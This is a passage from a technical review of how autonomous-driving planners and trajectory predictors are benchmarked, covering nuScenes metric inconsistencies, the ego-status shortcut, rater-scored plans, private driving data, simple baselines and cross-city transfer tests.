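| Li and colleagues, final step off | their own test | 0.66 m | 0.62% |
| Li and colleagues, final step on | their own test | 0.77 m | 0.51% |
| Sun and colleagues, final step off | box overlap | 0.61 m | 0.25% |
| Sun and colleagues, final step on | box overlap | 0.73 m | 0.61% |

The highest collision rate is five times the lowest. Many papers claim progress on the strength of much smaller differences.

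### Planning without cameras

In 2023 two groups showed that a model could do well on this test without any information about the traffic around it.

Zhai and colleagues at Baidu built AD-MLP, a small network with no camera or lidar input. It receives 21 numbers: the ego vehicle's last four positions and headings, its velocity, its acceleration and the navigation command. AD-MLP's L2 error was 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD, which uses six cameras. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%.

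With past positions and headings alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 m, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m. The command helps partly because researchers compute it from the recording, so it reveals something about where the driver went. "Left" means that the human driver ended up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. A real navigation system can indicate that the route turns left at the junction, but not whether the driver will get that far in three seconds or wait for the oncoming car.

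Li and colleagues objected to the past positions because a human driver produced them and a model under test would not have them. They removed these positions and called the resulting model Ego-MLP. Its only input is the ego status, meaning the vehicle's velocity, acceleration, turning rate and command. They scored it with the same code as several other models.

| Model | Cameras | Ego status in the planner | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
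|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | blank | yes | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD, modified | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, no ego status | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, no ego status | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

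UniAD and VAD matched Ego-MLP only when their planners also received ego status. Without it, both had a larger L2 error than a rule that drives straight at the current speed.

Much of this comes from the data. The ego vehicle drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, and a car on a straight road mostly continues its current motion over the next three seconds. The command is "straight" in 87% of the samples used for scoring.

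When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, its ability to detect objects and draw the map fell to zero, but its L2 error rose by only nine centimetres. In simulated rain, its collision rate improved slightly, from 0.33% to 0.29%. But when they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error jumped from 0.37 m to 3.19 m. VAD had learned to plan mostly from its speed. Blanking the images did raise the collision rate at the three-second horizon from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to about 62 of the 5,119 samples. The cameras helped in a small number of scenes, and the average over all scenes hid this. Without the ego status, blank images raised VAD's error from 1.25 m to 4.33 m, so the model can use its cameras when that input is missing.

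Li and colleagues do not dispute that a planner should know its own speed, but it is easy to make mistakes when comparing models that have this information with models that do not. UniAD and VAD both rely on an earlier perception network, BEVFormer, which takes in the ego status, including speed, before the planner runs. The official UniAD therefore had some access to ego status even though its planner did not take it as an input. Removing ego status from BEVFormer raised UniAD's error from 0.66 m to 1.03 m.

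Another of their experiments shows how the mix of scenes can make a planner score worse after it gains a useful ability. They trained a simple camera-based planner with no ego status, then trained a second version to recognise the road layout as well. The extra task raised the average L2 error from 0.55 m to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%. In turns, though, the collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Knowing the layout matters in turns, but they make up only 13% of the samples.

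The curb collision rate separates the models better, because Ego-MLP does worse on it than UniAD or VAD. But a model can also improve its curb collision rate by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, the model planned to stay almost still, and its curb collision rate improved to 1.23% even though its L2 error rose to 6.16 m.

The collision rates are also weak evidence because they rest on so few collisions. Zhai and colleagues pointed out that the gap between their 0.19% and VAD's 0.14% comes to two or three samples out of 4,819. That is roughly nine collisions against seven, and a count of nine would vary by about three by chance if the samples were independent. But neighbouring samples in a scene are nearly identical, so one awkward scene can produce a run of collisions, as the two standing-still scenes did in Look's comparison.

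Papers also differ in which samples they score. The validation split has 6,019 samples, but the last six in each of its 150 scenes have less than three seconds of recorded driving after them. Li and colleagues drop these, which leaves 5,119, while other papers score them on whatever future driving was recorded. ST-P3's original code filled in the missing positions with positions from a different scene, so its published scores are based on partly incorrect reference trajectories.

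Results from Lu and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a small version of VAD on 30% of the nuScenes training data, chosen for variety and difficulty, and it planned as well as a version trained on all of it: 0.68 m and 0.21% against 0.70 m and 0.25%. They concluded that well-chosen data can replace a larger amount. But the version trained on all the data had a far higher detection score, 36.1 against 25.6, and still planned no better. If a planner relies on the car's own speed and most roads are straight, better detection is unlikely to improve the planning score much.

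### The test in 2026

Researchers still report L2 error on nuScenes. In a survey of post-training published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues list errors of 0.19 to 0.44 m for twelve models, most of them built on large vision-language models. If all twelve used VAD's rule, the camera-free AD-MLP of 2023 would tie for third place at 0.29 m, and Ego-MLP would come tenth. Yang and colleagues do not give the rule behind each figure, but the figures for AutoVLA and ExploreVLA match the VAD-rule values that Sheng and colleagues report. They recommend treating such scores as auxiliary indicators, not as final evidence of driving quality.

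ExploreVLA, from Sheng and colleagues at Bosch, is typical of how nuScenes is now used. Their main results come from NAVSIM, a benchmark of short simulations that start from real recordings, and their nuScenes results are in the supplement. They skipped the second stage of training for nuScenes because they saw no established metric there that could serve as a reward. They report L2 error under both rules, 0.44 m and 0.77 m. Reporting both is an improvement on the tables of 2023, but for collisions they kept the older tests. Their model's collision rate of 0.10% ties with one other model for the lowest in their table. UniAD's rate is 0.12%, a difference of one plan in about 5,000 samples.

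Other fixes have spread unevenly. Look reports both rules and uses Li and colleagues' finer collision test alongside UniAD's. Sun and colleagues re-ran the released versions of UniAD and VAD on their box-overlap test instead of copying published numbers. They also did not give their planner the true speed, and trained the model to estimate it from the camera images. This removes the shortcut but puts their model at a disadvantage against models that read their speed directly, and a reader can't tell from the L2 column alone which models do.

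### Human ratings of plans

Even with better collision tests, accepting only one path as correct is still a problem. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Waymo's benchmark for end-to-end driving, in which people judge several paths instead.

The benchmark also uses harder scenes, which the researchers found by searching Waymo's driving logs for rare situations such as construction zones, animals on the road and vehicles cutting in. In one check on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules picked out 0.1% of the miles and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. The benchmark has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. The model receives images from eight cameras, a command, and the ego vehicle's velocity, acceleration and path over the past four seconds, and must plan the next five seconds.

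At chosen moments in each segment, expert raters score three five-second paths from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The researchers made sure that at least one of the three scored above 6, so every rated moment has an acceptable path. The Rater Feedback Score measures how well the model's plan matches the raters' preferences.

Suppose raters score three paths through the junction: 9 for waiting behind the cyclist, 7 for passing with plenty of room, and 2 for squeezing past. The human driver waited. A plan that passes with plenty of room may end 15 m from the recorded position, a very large displacement error, but it resembles the path rated 7. A plan that squeezes past slowly might end close to the recorded position, with a small displacement error, while resembling the path rated 2. The rater score still depends partly on distance, because the scorer has to compare the plan with the rated paths,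 but it uses three graded reference paths instead of one recorded path.

Xu and colleagues considered a score based on simulated collisions but rejected it for these scenes. Such a score requires the position and future path of every obstacle, and a flock of birds has no bounding box. It would also penalise a car for leaving the road, even when that is the right way to avoid a crash.

The recordings also mix human and autonomous driving, so for some segments the displacement error measures the distance from a path that Waymo's software drove. That path may be good, but it is not evidence of what a human would do.

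Yang and colleagues report both rater scores and average displacement error (ADE) for four models. Higher rater scores are better, and the table gives ADE over the first three seconds and over all five.

| Model | Rater Feedback Score | ADE, 5 s | ADE, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.990 | 2.740 m | 1.210 m |
| Fast-dDrive | 7.823 | 2.907 m | 1.254 m |
| NoRD | 7.709 | 2.893 m | 1.250 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.958 m | 1.351 m |

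The scenes look much harder than those in nuScenes. AutoVLA's average error over three seconds is 1.35 m on these scenes and 0.60 m on nuScenes, though the two figures may come from differently trained versions of the model. The rater score and the displacement error rank the same models best and worst but reverse the middle two, whose errors differ by about a centimetre. This is weak evidence that the scores agree, because all four models learned by imitating recorded driving and their plans may stay close to the recorded path in most scenes. The two scores would differ most for a model that often chooses a good path the driver did not take.

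## Self-collected and private driving data

Most of the tests described so far use public recordings, so readers can repeat the tests to check a score. Developers also test on driving data they record themselves. Some release these recordings, but others keep them private, so outsiders cannot check the scores or run other models on the same scenes.

### Why developers record their own data

A planner has to work with the sensors of the car it will drive, and public datasets rarely match them. nuScenes has images from six cameras. The Chinese company Xiaomi records with 11 cameras and a lidar, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which describes a model that generates driving video. Xiaomi's dataset, MiData, also covers underground garages, car parks and rural roads.

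Companies collect driving data in places and conditions that suit the product. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers write a specification before recording starts. It sets out how much driving they need from each country, in which weather and light, on city streets or motorways, and how many different traffic lights and signs the recordings must contain. Public datasets may not meet these requirements. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset dominate research, but together they cover only a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*).

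Finding rare events takes a lot of driving data, and few university groups could search millions of miles of it, as Waymo's researchers did for WOD-E2E. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and that Waymo was searching more than 100 million autonomous miles for poor driving. By comparison, the largest public prediction dataset of 2020 held about 16,000 miles.

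Companies also have reasons not to publish. Recordings show faces and number plates, and Yoo and colleagues note that they can reveal where people live and which routes they take every day. The data and the models trained on them are valuable to competitors. Wayve, a British self-driving company, published a technical report and demonstration videos of GAIA-1, its model for generating driving video, but no code or model weights. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say this was to protect intellectual property.

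### From ChauffeurNet to the company papers of 2026

Bansal and colleagues trained ChauffeurNet on about 26 million examples from Waymo's own driving, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. They tested it on 10,000 other examples, in simulation, and on a real car. No outsider can rerun any of these tests, including the one in which the model that drove worse had the smaller displacement error.

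When Caesar and colleagues proposed nuPlan in 2021, they described four learned planners, including ChauffeurNet, that their developers had tested on unpublished data. Two were tested only in open loop, one of them over a horizon of just three seconds, and the other two in both open and closed loop.

In 2020, the ride-hailing company Lyft released a dataset of 1,118 hours of driving. Houston, Chen and colleagues (2020) wrote in *One Thousand and One Hours* that industrial labs had developed the leading prediction models almost exclusively on internal data, and that Bansal and colleagues had demonstrated their training method, ChauffeurNet, only on a proprietary dataset with "no available open equivalent". Lyft's dataset is close in size to the 1,440 hours used for ChauffeurNet, and Houston and colleagues trained a planner on it with a version of ChauffeurNet's method. But the recordings cover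 a narrow range of driving. Twenty cars drove one 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto, California, between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and cyclists make up only 1.6% of the labelled road users.

Public datasets have grown since then, but companies still report internal tests. EMMA, a 2025 planner from Waymo, writes out its path as text. Guan and colleagues class the evidence for it as Waymo or internal offline tests. Xiaomi's researchers trained *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* on both public datasets and MiData. Other groups can compare their own models with its planning results on NAVSIM and its driving video results on nuScenes, but not with its long driving simulations, which Xiaomi tested on internal data.

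### How many datasets there are, and who uses them

Yoo and colleagues counted the papers that introduce new real-world driving data. They gathered more than 26,000 papers that cite at least one of five well-known datasets, used a language model to pick out likely candidates from titles and abstracts, and checked the candidates by hand. They found 647 papers from 2012 to 2026 (an appendix gives 642), with data from nearly 50 countries. A few of these datasets receive the overwhelming majority of citations, and hundreds have few or none.

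The count does not measure how often researchers test prediction or planning models on their own recordings, because the language model was told to reject papers whose main contribution is a method, even if the researchers had collected a little data for it. A paper like ChauffeurNet would be excluded for this reason.

A paper about a dataset doesn't guarantee that others can use the data. Yoo and colleagues describe broken download links, labels too sparse for trajectory prediction, and formats that each need their own loading software. China has produced the most datasets, but they receive fewer citations, which Yoo and colleagues partly attribute to restricted access and licensing. They also consider whether researchers avoid little-known datasets because the data are worse, but they say nobody has a systematic way to tell the poor datasets from the valuable ones. Whatever the reason,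 if only the makers of a released dataset use it, every score on it comes from them, and readers can compare little more than they could with a private dataset.

Zhou and colleagues counted the use of private data in a neighbouring field, software that generates traffic scenarios for tests. Of the frameworks they compared, 12 used public datasets and eight used self-collected or internal ones, including two that used both. Six of these 18 frameworks therefore used only private data. Zhou and colleagues mark the training data of four more frameworks as inaccessible. All these data were for building scenario generators, not testing planners, so the share of planning papers that use private data could be quite different.

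### What outsiders cannot check

If a company reports that its planner has an L2 error of 0.6 m on internal recordings, outsiders cannot check whether the scenes are busy junctions or empty motorways, or whether the scoring contains mistakes. UniAD's published collision rates differ by a factor of about five, and researchers could work out why because anyone can download both nuScenes and the model. On a private dataset, the same problem would probably have gone unnoticed.

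The developers also choose the scenes. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the data flywheel, a loop in which a company finds the scenes its current model got wrong, corrects the labels and retrains the model. The loop is a good way to improve a model, but the scenes it collects are a bad test for comparing the new model with the old one. Suppose the two models each fail in 10% of all scenes, independently of each other. In a test made up of scenes where the old model failed, the old model fails in every scene and the new one in only 10%, although they are equally good.

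The choice of scenes matters on public data too. Xiaomi's researchers tested one driving policy on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes that they describe as representative. Another group can compare its model with this policy only by running the model on the same scenes.

Developers who use private data have to train rival models on it themselves, and they have more reason to tune their own model. Suppose two models are equally good, and the error of each varies between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02 m. If the developers train their own model 20 times, report the run that scored best on the test, and train the rival once, their model's error will appear almost 0.04 m lower on average. On a public dataset, the rival's developers can train their model again and report a better run.

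A rival model may also receive different inputs, which can matter more than the amount of training data. Houston and colleagues trained one prediction model on 1% of their data, with one second of each road user's past movement, and its ADE over five seconds was 1.08 m. Another model, trained on all the data but without past movement, had an ADE of 1.64 m. If a company's model gets a longer history or a better map than the retrained rival, the comparison may measure that advantage rather than the model's design.

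The company's own software usually produces the paths that count as correct. Lyft's perception system produced the labels in its dataset, and Lyft had trained that system on data from the same route. If a planner gets its view of the road from the same software that produced the labels, both can contain the same mistakes. If the software misses a cyclist, the cyclist is missing from both the planner's input and the labels, so a plan that runs through the cyclist is not penalised. Public datasets use automatic labels too, but outsiders can inspect them. Caesar and colleagues could criticise Lyft's tracks as often noisy because Lyft had published them.

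Small samples add to the uncertainty. To test whether ChauffeurNet could pass a parked car, Bansal and colleagues simulated four places with five starting speeds each, or 20 variants. The full model collided in two of them (10%) and the earlier versions in about half, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But even if the variants were independent, two collisions in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. Bansal and colleagues warn that the 10% does not measure absolute performance, because in the fastest variants the car had too little time to steer around the obstacle.

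A large number of examples can also represent little driving. ChauffeurNet's 26 million training examples cover 60 days of driving, or about five examples a second. At that rate, 10,000 test examples amount to about 33 minutes. Test examples are more informative if they come from many separate drives, so a paper should report the number of drives as well as the number of examples.

Training and test drives can overlap as well. Lyft assigned each of its 20 cars to the training, validation or test set, but the test cars drive the same 6.8-mile route as the training cars, which had covered that distance about 2,000 times. A training car and a test car could even have recorded the same traffic from different positions. The split suits a service on one busy route, which Houston and colleagues had in mind, but the score does not support claims about streets where the cars never drove. Readers can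 see this because Lyft published the route and the split. A company that reports a private test on "unseen drives" could mean a new city or the same commute the next morning.

### Comparing each model with a simple rule

Developers can fix part of the problem without releasing anything. They can run a simple rule on the same scenes and report its error next to the model's. For prediction, the usual rule is constant velocity, which assumes that every road user keeps its present speed and direction. The model's improvement over the rule is

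improvement = 1 − (model's error / rule's error)

Suppose paper A reports an ADE of 0.6 m on self-collected data where a constant-velocity baseline gets 0.7 m, and paper B reports 1.2 m on different data where the same baseline gets 3.0 m. A's model reduces the baseline's error by only 14% and B's by 60%, even though A's ADE is half of B's.

Dividing a model's error by the rule's error corrects for much of the difference in difficulty between datasets. Slow traffic, parked cars and short forecasts reduce both errors, so a low ADE on such data no longer looks impressive. The ratio also shows when a model does no better than the rule, as with the single-path pedestrian predictors that Zabolotnii and colleagues tested in Estonia.

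It still does not show that B's model is better than A's, because the same model could produce both results. Suppose that 10% of road users turn in A's data and 70% turn in B's. Suppose also that the model's average error is 0.50 m for road users who go straight and 1.50 m for those who turn, compared with 0.32 m and 4.15 m for constant velocity.

| | Going straight | Turning | A's data | B's data |
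|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ADE | 0.50 m | 1.50 m | 0.60 m | 1.20 m |
| Constant velocity's ADE | 0.32 m | 4.15 m | 0.70 m | 3.00 m |
| Improvement | −56% | 64% | 14% | 60% |

The model is worse than the rule on straight roads and much better in turns, so its overall improvement depends on how many road users turn. Reporting the improvement separately for straight driving, turning and stopping would remove most of this dependence, if papers define these manoeuvres the same way.

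The rule's accuracy also depends on how developers estimate each road user's current speed. If the software calculates it from two noisy positions and is wrong by 0.5 m/s, the forecast for a steadily moving car is 2.5 m off after five seconds. Averaging the speed over a full second would usually reduce the rule's error, and so reduce the learned model's improvement over it.

Noisy labels also limit how much any model can reduce its error. Suppose A's recorded positions are so noisy that even a perfect forecast would score 0.55 m. A's model has then removed 0.10 m of the 0.15 m of error that any model could remove, or 67%. If a perfect forecast would score 0.20 m on B's data, B's model has removed 1.8 m of a possible 2.8 m, or 64%, so A's model now looks slightly better.

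Houston and colleagues do not include a constant-velocity baseline in their prediction results. Their best model reached an ADE of 0.77 m over five seconds, but without the baseline, readers can't tell how much of this accuracy came from steady traffic on a familiar route. Anyone can calculate the baseline from the public data, but when a company keeps its data private, only the company can provide it.

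The same correction works for planners, using a simple planning rule. A company could run the drive-straight rule from Li and colleagues' nuScenes test on its own recordings in an afternoon.

### What private tests are good for

A private test can be better evidence than any public benchmark for those who hold the data. A company deciding whether to update its cars needs to know how the new model performs with the company's sensors on the streets where its cars drive. The company can run the old and new versions on identical scenes, look at every failure and add scenes when it finds a gap in the test.

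Private data gives outside readers weaker evidence, but comparisons within one paper can still be useful. Bansal and colleagues changed one part of ChauffeurNet at a time and ran every version through the same simulated situations. Collisions with a parked car fell from about half the variants of that situation to a tenth because of changes to the training, not easier scenes. How often the model would hit parked cars in real traffic remains unknown.

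Private data can also be a useful check on public rankings. When hundreds of groups try ideas on the same public test scenes and publish those that score well, some of the progress comes from fitting those scenes. Other groups cannot tune their models to private recordings they have never seen, though the owner can still overfit by testing on them repeatedly.

Data from new places have also exposed weaknesses that the popular datasets did not. The drives in Estonia are one example, and Yoo and colleagues found more failures when they ran current models on little-used datasets.

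### How to make such tests comparable

A company can keep its training data private and release only the test scenes. A small test set can be enough: researchers have compared many planners on the nuScenes validation split, which contains only 50 minutes of driving. Blurring faces and number plates removes only some of the privacy risk, because the recordings still show homes and routes. Once the scenes are public, other groups can also tune their models to them.

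A hidden test server, like the one Caesar and colleagues proposed for nuPlan, keeps the scenes private but lets competing methods run on them. Entrants have to submit their code, because if they sent only finished plans, the organisers would have to release the inputs and closed-loop testing would be impossible.

Hidden test sets also have drawbacks. Guan and colleagues note that those of WOD-E2E prevent researchers from fully reproducing results on their own machines. The server also has to stay online, and Yoo and colleagues warn that a shared platform can suddenly become inaccessible if it loses its funding. A host that enters its own model also has access to scenes that its rivals cannot see.

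A company can avoid training a baseline badly by running a rival's public checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained model, as released. Sun and colleagues did this with the UniAD and VAD checkpoints on nuScenes. On private data, however, a checkpoint trained with nuScenes' six cameras may fail simply because the company's cameras are in different positions on the car. A fair comparison would therefore include both the released checkpoint and the same model after further training on the company's data with the published settings. The company should also report its own model's score on a public benchmark, so that readers have at least one result they can compare directly.

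Guan and colleagues sort published work into four levels of reproducibility.

| Level | What is public | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-only | results | read the numbers and look for inconsistencies |
| Inference-reproducible | code or checkpoints for running the model | test the trained model |
| Training-reproducible | training scripts, data processing and settings | train the model again |
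| Benchmark-reproducible | stable official metrics, versions and evaluation software | compare models independently under the same rules |

Guan and colleagues argue that a result backed only by a paper should count for less than one with code, checkpoints and official benchmark entries. In their table of 20 representative methods and benchmarks, 11 have runnable public code, four have partial releases and three are public evaluation resources. Only ChauffeurNet and EMMA are paper-only. Private work is probably much more common than in the table, because they left out proprietary systems that lacked enough technical detail to compare.

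Even if a company publishes all its code, others may be unable to check its main result when the data is private. Zhou and colleagues score scenario generators out of 100 for accessibility, with points for code, a working pipeline, a documented software environment, available models and good instructions. Using a public dataset earns at most five bonus points, and the total cannot exceed 100, so a framework that relies entirely on private data can still get full marks. Among the six frameworks they scored in detail, GAIA-1 had the most citations, 359, but scored only 10. TrafficGen, trained on Waymo's public data, scored 100.

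A company that can release nothing can still describe its test. Guan and colleagues ask authors to report the sensors, the length of the history, the rules for filtering scenes, the number of training runs and the confidence intervals. For private data, a useful report would also give the number of separate drives, state whether any test road appears in the training data, and list the simple rule's error for each manoeuvre. With those errors, readers of papers A and B could have seen that the two models were equally accurate.

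## Tests of transfer between datasets and cities

A held-out test set usually comes from the same cities, cars and labelling software as the training data. In a transfer test, researchers train a model on one dataset or in one city and test it on another. They call the test zero-shot if the model gets no training data from the second dataset or city. Transfer tests are the most direct way to use recordings to check whether a model will work somewhere new. But a score can also fall because the two datasets measure, label or store traffic differently, so researchers first convert them to a common form.

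### Converting datasets to a common form

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, combined nuScenes, Argoverse 2, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan in one framework for predicting vehicle paths. Because the datasets use different file formats, they used ScenarioNet, a tool built for traffic simulation, to convert each one into a common scene description with a map and labelled objects, and extended it to read Argoverse 2. Another tool, trajdata, provides one interface to several trajectory datasets, and Yoo and colleagues point to 123D as a newer tool that also covers sensor data.

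The datasets' contents also need matching, because their official history lengths and forecast horizons differ. Feng and colleagues cut every recording to eight seconds, with ten positions a second, and had the models predict the last six seconds from the first two. They respaced the map points to 0.5 m, although nuScenes maps are only precise to about 1 m. They left out features that some datasets lack, such as vehicle size, and scored all predictions with Brier-minFDE over six paths.

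After this conversion, the scores cannot be compared with those on any official leaderboard. nuScenes is labeled only twice a second, so most of its positions at ten per second are interpolated and smoother than real measurements. The experiments also cover only vehicles, so they provide no evidence about the cyclist at the junction.

### Prediction on another dataset

Feng and colleagues trained three prediction models on each dataset and tested every trained model on all the datasets. The table gives the Brier-minFDE (lower is better) of the largest model, MTR. Scores are comparable only within a column, because each column has its own test scenes.

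| Training data | Paths | Test: nuScenes | Test: Argoverse 2 | Test: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Every model did worse on datasets it was not trained on, but by very different amounts. The Waymo-trained model was only 8% worse on nuScenes than the nuScenes-trained model, while the nuScenes-trained model's score on Waymo was more than three times the Waymo-trained model's. The last row shows the value of more data, but it is not a transfer result, because the training data included the test dataset.

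To test whether Waymo's advantage comes only from its size, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot, the smallest of the three models, on 30,000 paths from each dataset. The Waymo-trained version was then 31% worse on nuScenes than the version trained on nuScenes, up from 11% when it had all of Waymo's data. Size therefore matters a lot, but Waymo's data still transferred best at equal size. Feng and colleagues attribute this to variety. Waymo's data contain about twice the share of turns, and a simple extrapolation predicts the path to within 10 m for only 24% of its vehicles, against 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

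The model that did best on the dataset it was trained on was often not the best on other datasets. AutoBot ranked last of the three models on every dataset when trained and tested on the same one, but first in four of the six transfers. *STEP* (2025) reports a similar change in ranking on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. FJMP and Wayformer performed about equally well when trained and tested on Argoverse 2, but FJMP did much worse than Wayformer on rounD, where a third model, ADAPT, generally did best without extra training.

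Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, asked whether the size of the drop can be predicted. They trained a network to summarise each scene from 24 datasets as 32 numbers, then used KL divergence to measure how badly one dataset's summaries stand in for another's. The divergence was 358 when Waymo's data stood in for nuScenes and 36,602 the other way round. They then trained a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23. Over the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. Comparing average speeds alone gave 0.62.

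The correlation is strong, but it is computed from raw error, which is higher on test sets with fast traffic whatever the training data. The scores cover only three seconds, the shortest horizon among the datasets with official test splits. The method also needs recordings from the new place, which a developer may not have.

### Separating the causes of a drop

A model's score can drop on a new dataset because the roads and drivers, the sensors and labels, or the data processing are different. A developer who wants to know how the model will perform on new streets has to separate these causes.

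Researchers can isolate the effects of roads and behaviour by comparing cities within one dataset. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three nuPlan cities. The table again gives Brier-minFDE.

| Trained in | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The Singapore model had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues expected because traffic there drives on the left. But the side of the road is not the only difference that matters, because the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh, where traffic drives on the right as in Boston, than in Singapore.

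Even when two datasets share a file structure, a drop in performance between them can have more than one cause. *Beyond Features* (2025) compares QCNet models trained on Argoverse 2 and on L4, a dataset with an identical structure. Each model did best on the dataset it was trained on. L4 is mostly German, includes rural roads and speeds up to 150 km/h, and divides lanes into segments differently, so the drop could come from the driving or from the map.

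Researchers can isolate the effect of the sensors by keeping the scenes and changing the images. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) added motion blur to the nuScenes validation images. The planner SparseDrive's collision rate was 0.37% on the blurred images, against 0.14% on the normal ones. However, SparseDrive's L2 error was unexpectedly lower on low-light images (0.58 m) than on normal ones (0.65 m), so the results on altered and normal images may not be exactly comparable.

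Reported errors can differ widely even when two groups run what looks like the same experiment. Yasarla and colleagues trained SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes and got an L2 error of 0.90 m in Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports errors of 1.06, 1.08 and 1.32 m for the same transfer in three Singapore districts, so any average of the three is at least 0.16 m higher. Differences in model size, training schedule or scoring rule could explain this gap, which is larger than many claimed improvements.

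### Planning in an unfamiliar city

*CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard nuScenes split has both cities in both training and test, so it does not measure transfer between them. Yasarla and colleagues separated the cities and tested two planners, first without data from the target city and then after further training (fine-tuning) on human driving recorded there. Each cell gives the L2 error and the collision rate.

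| Planner | Transfer | No target data | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive-S | Boston to Singapore | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 0.54 m, 0.11% |
| SparseDrive-S | Singapore to Boston | 1.01 m, 0.24% | 0.67 m, 0.12% |
| VAD-T | Boston to Singapore | 1.25 m, 0.43% | 1.19 m, 0.26% |
| VAD-T | Singapore to Boston | 1.16 m, 0.22% | 1.11 m, 0.19% |

In Singapore, fine-tuning cut SparseDrive's error by about 40% and VAD's by 4%. Yasarla and colleagues classify SparseDrive as a model that uses ego status and VAD as one that doesn't. Ego status means the same thing in every city, so SparseDrive's lower errors may partly come from relying on it, the shortcut that Li and colleagues found in nuScenes.

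The amount of target data needed also varied by city. A random 5% of Boston's training samples gave SparseDrive 72% of the improvement in L2 error that the full Boston set gave, while 5% of Singapore's samples gave only 4% of the improvement from the full Singapore set.

A planner can have similar L2 errors in two cities but different collision rates. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, SparseDrive trained on Boston data had almost the same L2 error in One-North and Queenstown, but its collision rate was 0.45% in One-North and 0.10% in Queenstown. Its rate in Boston was 0.01%, which probably reflects a single plan, since the validation split has only about 6,000 samples.

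Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, measured transfer in closed loop on nine-second nuPlan scenarios. Their driving model reads nearby vehicles and the map instead of camera images, so a change of camera cannot explain a drop in performance. After imitation training in Boston, it reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios. They then trained it further by having copies of it drive together in a simulator built from Singapore's map, rewarding it for reaching the goal and penalizing it for crashing, leaving the road or straying from its original human-like driving.

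The success rate rose above 90% without training on any recordings of Singapore drivers. Because the map supplied the missing information, this is good evidence that much of the original loss came from differences in road layout and driving side. But success here means getting close to the goal in time, which the reward also encouraged, so a car that clips another vehicle on the way can still count as successful.

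### Streets that appear in both training and test data

A model's test score on the dataset it was trained on may be too high, because it can come partly from memorizing the roads. As on Lyft's single route, the usual public splits can put different drives on the same street into both the training and test sets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) cites earlier measurements that put this overlap at about 85% for the standard nuScenes split and 54% for Argoverse 2.

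Poh and colleagues compared SparseDrive on the standard nuScenes split and on a split whose training and test scenes come from separate areas. On the second split, its L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m, its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, and its mapping accuracy fell by 59%. Some of this could be because the second split's test scenes are harder. The model's detection score also fell, from 0.418 to 0.328, which suggests harder scenes because remembering a street should help less with detecting cars that were not there before than with mapping.

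Poh and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment on NAVSIM, the benchmark of short simulations from real recordings. In its original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They trained each model once on that split and once on a split by area, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. NAVSIM scores plans from 0 to 100 and gives zero to any plan that leaves the road.

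| Model | Sensors | Original split | Split by area | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | cameras, lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | none | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its drop in score gives a rough idea of how much the change of training scenes matters on its own. The other evidence also suggests that DiffusionDrive had memorised places. Its score fell by 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 m in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. When trained on the original split, it drew the road almost as accurately outside the cameras' view as inside it.

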